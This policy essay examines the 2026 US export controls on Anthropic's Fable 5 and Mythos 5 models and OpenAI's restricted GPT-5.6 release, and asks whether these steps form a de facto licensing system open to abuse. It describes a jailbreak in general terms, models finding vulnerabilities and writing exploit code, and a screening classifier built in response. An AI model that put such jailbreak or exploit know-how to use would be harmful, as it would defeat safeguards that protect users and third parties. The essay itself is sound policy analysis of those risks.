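The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had not used either power this way before. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote access to cloud software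 was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it regulate such access.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company. The department often sends these letters to semiconductor exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require a review.

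Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. It complied and negotiated. Suing would have been difficult, because the export control statute exempts most decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action. Challengers are mostly limited to arguing that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

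### The evidence against Fable 5

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave no details of the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

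Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

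The tests are Anthropic's own, but they suggest this jailbreak was not an emergency. The government had a better case if it was worried about future jailbreaks. Anthropic had called Mythos too risky to distribute widely and expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

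Officials also blamed the company's conduct. David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said a fix or a pause would have avoided the order. Although the legal grounds concerned the model, the decision to use them depended partly on how the company had responded.

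### How the controls on Anthropic ended

On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

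Anthropic also had to promise to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. After the controls ended, Anthropic continued to coordinate with officials on which partners could use Mythos 5.

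### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release its next model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says this was the first such request to an American company before a release. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

GPT-5.6's release was restricted because of the model's capabilities. OpenAI and the administration considered it about as capable as Mythos 5, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox but had not turned them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI judged that the model stayed below the "critical" level in the company's safety framework.

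Officials cited no legal power, so OpenAI had no order to appeal. It could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It complied but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

On 8 July Mills reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a full release after CAISI's tests. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But according to the Miami Herald, Lutnick had announced a week earlier that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The official also overstated the June order Trump signed by saying that it bars mandatory licensing.

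### The unpublished framework and practice by December

The administration said it finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered.

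Mills obtained an outline of the framework from people briefed at the White House. A covered model has closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. An inspector could check these conditions without testing the model. But officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions, so the review could miss months of internal use.

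CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Later that month, the White House Accord added voluntary commitments on auditors and internal controls. In December, Hashim and colleagues still treated government review before release as the administration's existing approach, which the MONITOR Act would write into law. Review was therefore voluntary, but the government could use export controls against a company that didn't cooperate.

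### Whether this was licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

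Kessler's testimony supports this reading. He told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. Anthropic's case closely resembled licensing because the company needed permission to restore its models, accepted continuing conditions and faced renewed controls if it broke them.

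The administration's best reply is that a developer that has received no such letter can still legally release a model without asking for permission. The framework does not cover open models. Officials described the action against Anthropic as a last resort after hours of calls, and Sacks said they hoped Fable 5 would return as soon as possible. By this account, the government recalled one product and did not set up a permit system.

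This reply works for most of the industry but not for the few companies with models as capable as Mythos. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at that level would have to go through the government first. These companies were in one respect worse off than licence holders, because they could not look up which models needed approval or how to get it.

### The danger of political abuse

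The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It is more worried that secrecy could let a president give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in, or secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics.

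No one has shown that any of these examples has happened. But Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department made many people suspect retaliation. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the argument for entity-based regulation, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the export controls were "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Anthropic evidently thought personal relations mattered, since it had a co-founder and its head of public policy lead the talks because Amodei had clashed with the administration.

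The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later are evidence against a purely personal motive. Sacks also denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. The government has not published its reasons, so outsiders can't determine the motive.

Congress could make such abuse harder. ARI proposes letting only senior officials in named posts issue emergency orders. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The table combines these rules with others that a statute could add.

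| Safeguard | What happened in June | What a statute could require |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A private letter without details of the jailbreak | Published grounds, with dangerous technical details removed |
| Notice | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | Time to fix the problem, unless waiting is too dangerous |
| Deadline | "Until further notice" | Automatic expiry after 72 hours without a request to a court |
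| Court review | Possible on narrow grounds | A fast ruling on the evidence |
| Equal treatment | An order for Anthropic and a request to OpenAI | The same test for every model of similar ability |
| Early access | A list of users that Lutnick could change at will | Published criteria for choosing trusted partners |

Under ARI's rule, the government would have had to go to court by the evening of 15 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House members from each party asked Lutnick for much of the missing information. Their questions included whether other models had the same capability and what would lead him to lift the controls.

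Officials have good reason to keep some information secret. Publishing a jailbreak would help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them. But a judge can examine classified evidence in private, and the government can publish the rules for choosing trusted partners without revealing attack methods.

### Whether rules about conduct would be harder to abuse

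Test results influenced the decisions on both companies' models, but officials published no threshold for passing, so nobody outside the government can say what result was good enough. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but a report from Amazon outweighed that work within a day. CAISI tested both models before their full releases.

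A statute with a public threshold would have given Anthropic a better defence. The company could run Amazon's technique on competing models and show that they behaved the same way, which is strong evidence of unequal treatment under a law that applies one standard to all. It could do much less to challenge a classified benchmark.

Some grounds based on conduct, such as hiding a theft or refusing an inspector, would be harder to abuse because a judge could check them against documents. But "lack of seriousness" is also a judgement about conduct, and an official could apply it to almost any executive who disagreed with the government. The supply chain designation also targeted the company, and it followed a disagreement over contract terms, not a test result.

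Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the June order could also make developers less open with the government about their models.

An abusive order against a whole company would usually do more damage than one against a single model. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but could still use all the company's other models. If officials had suspended Anthropic's permission to operate, customers would have lost those too.
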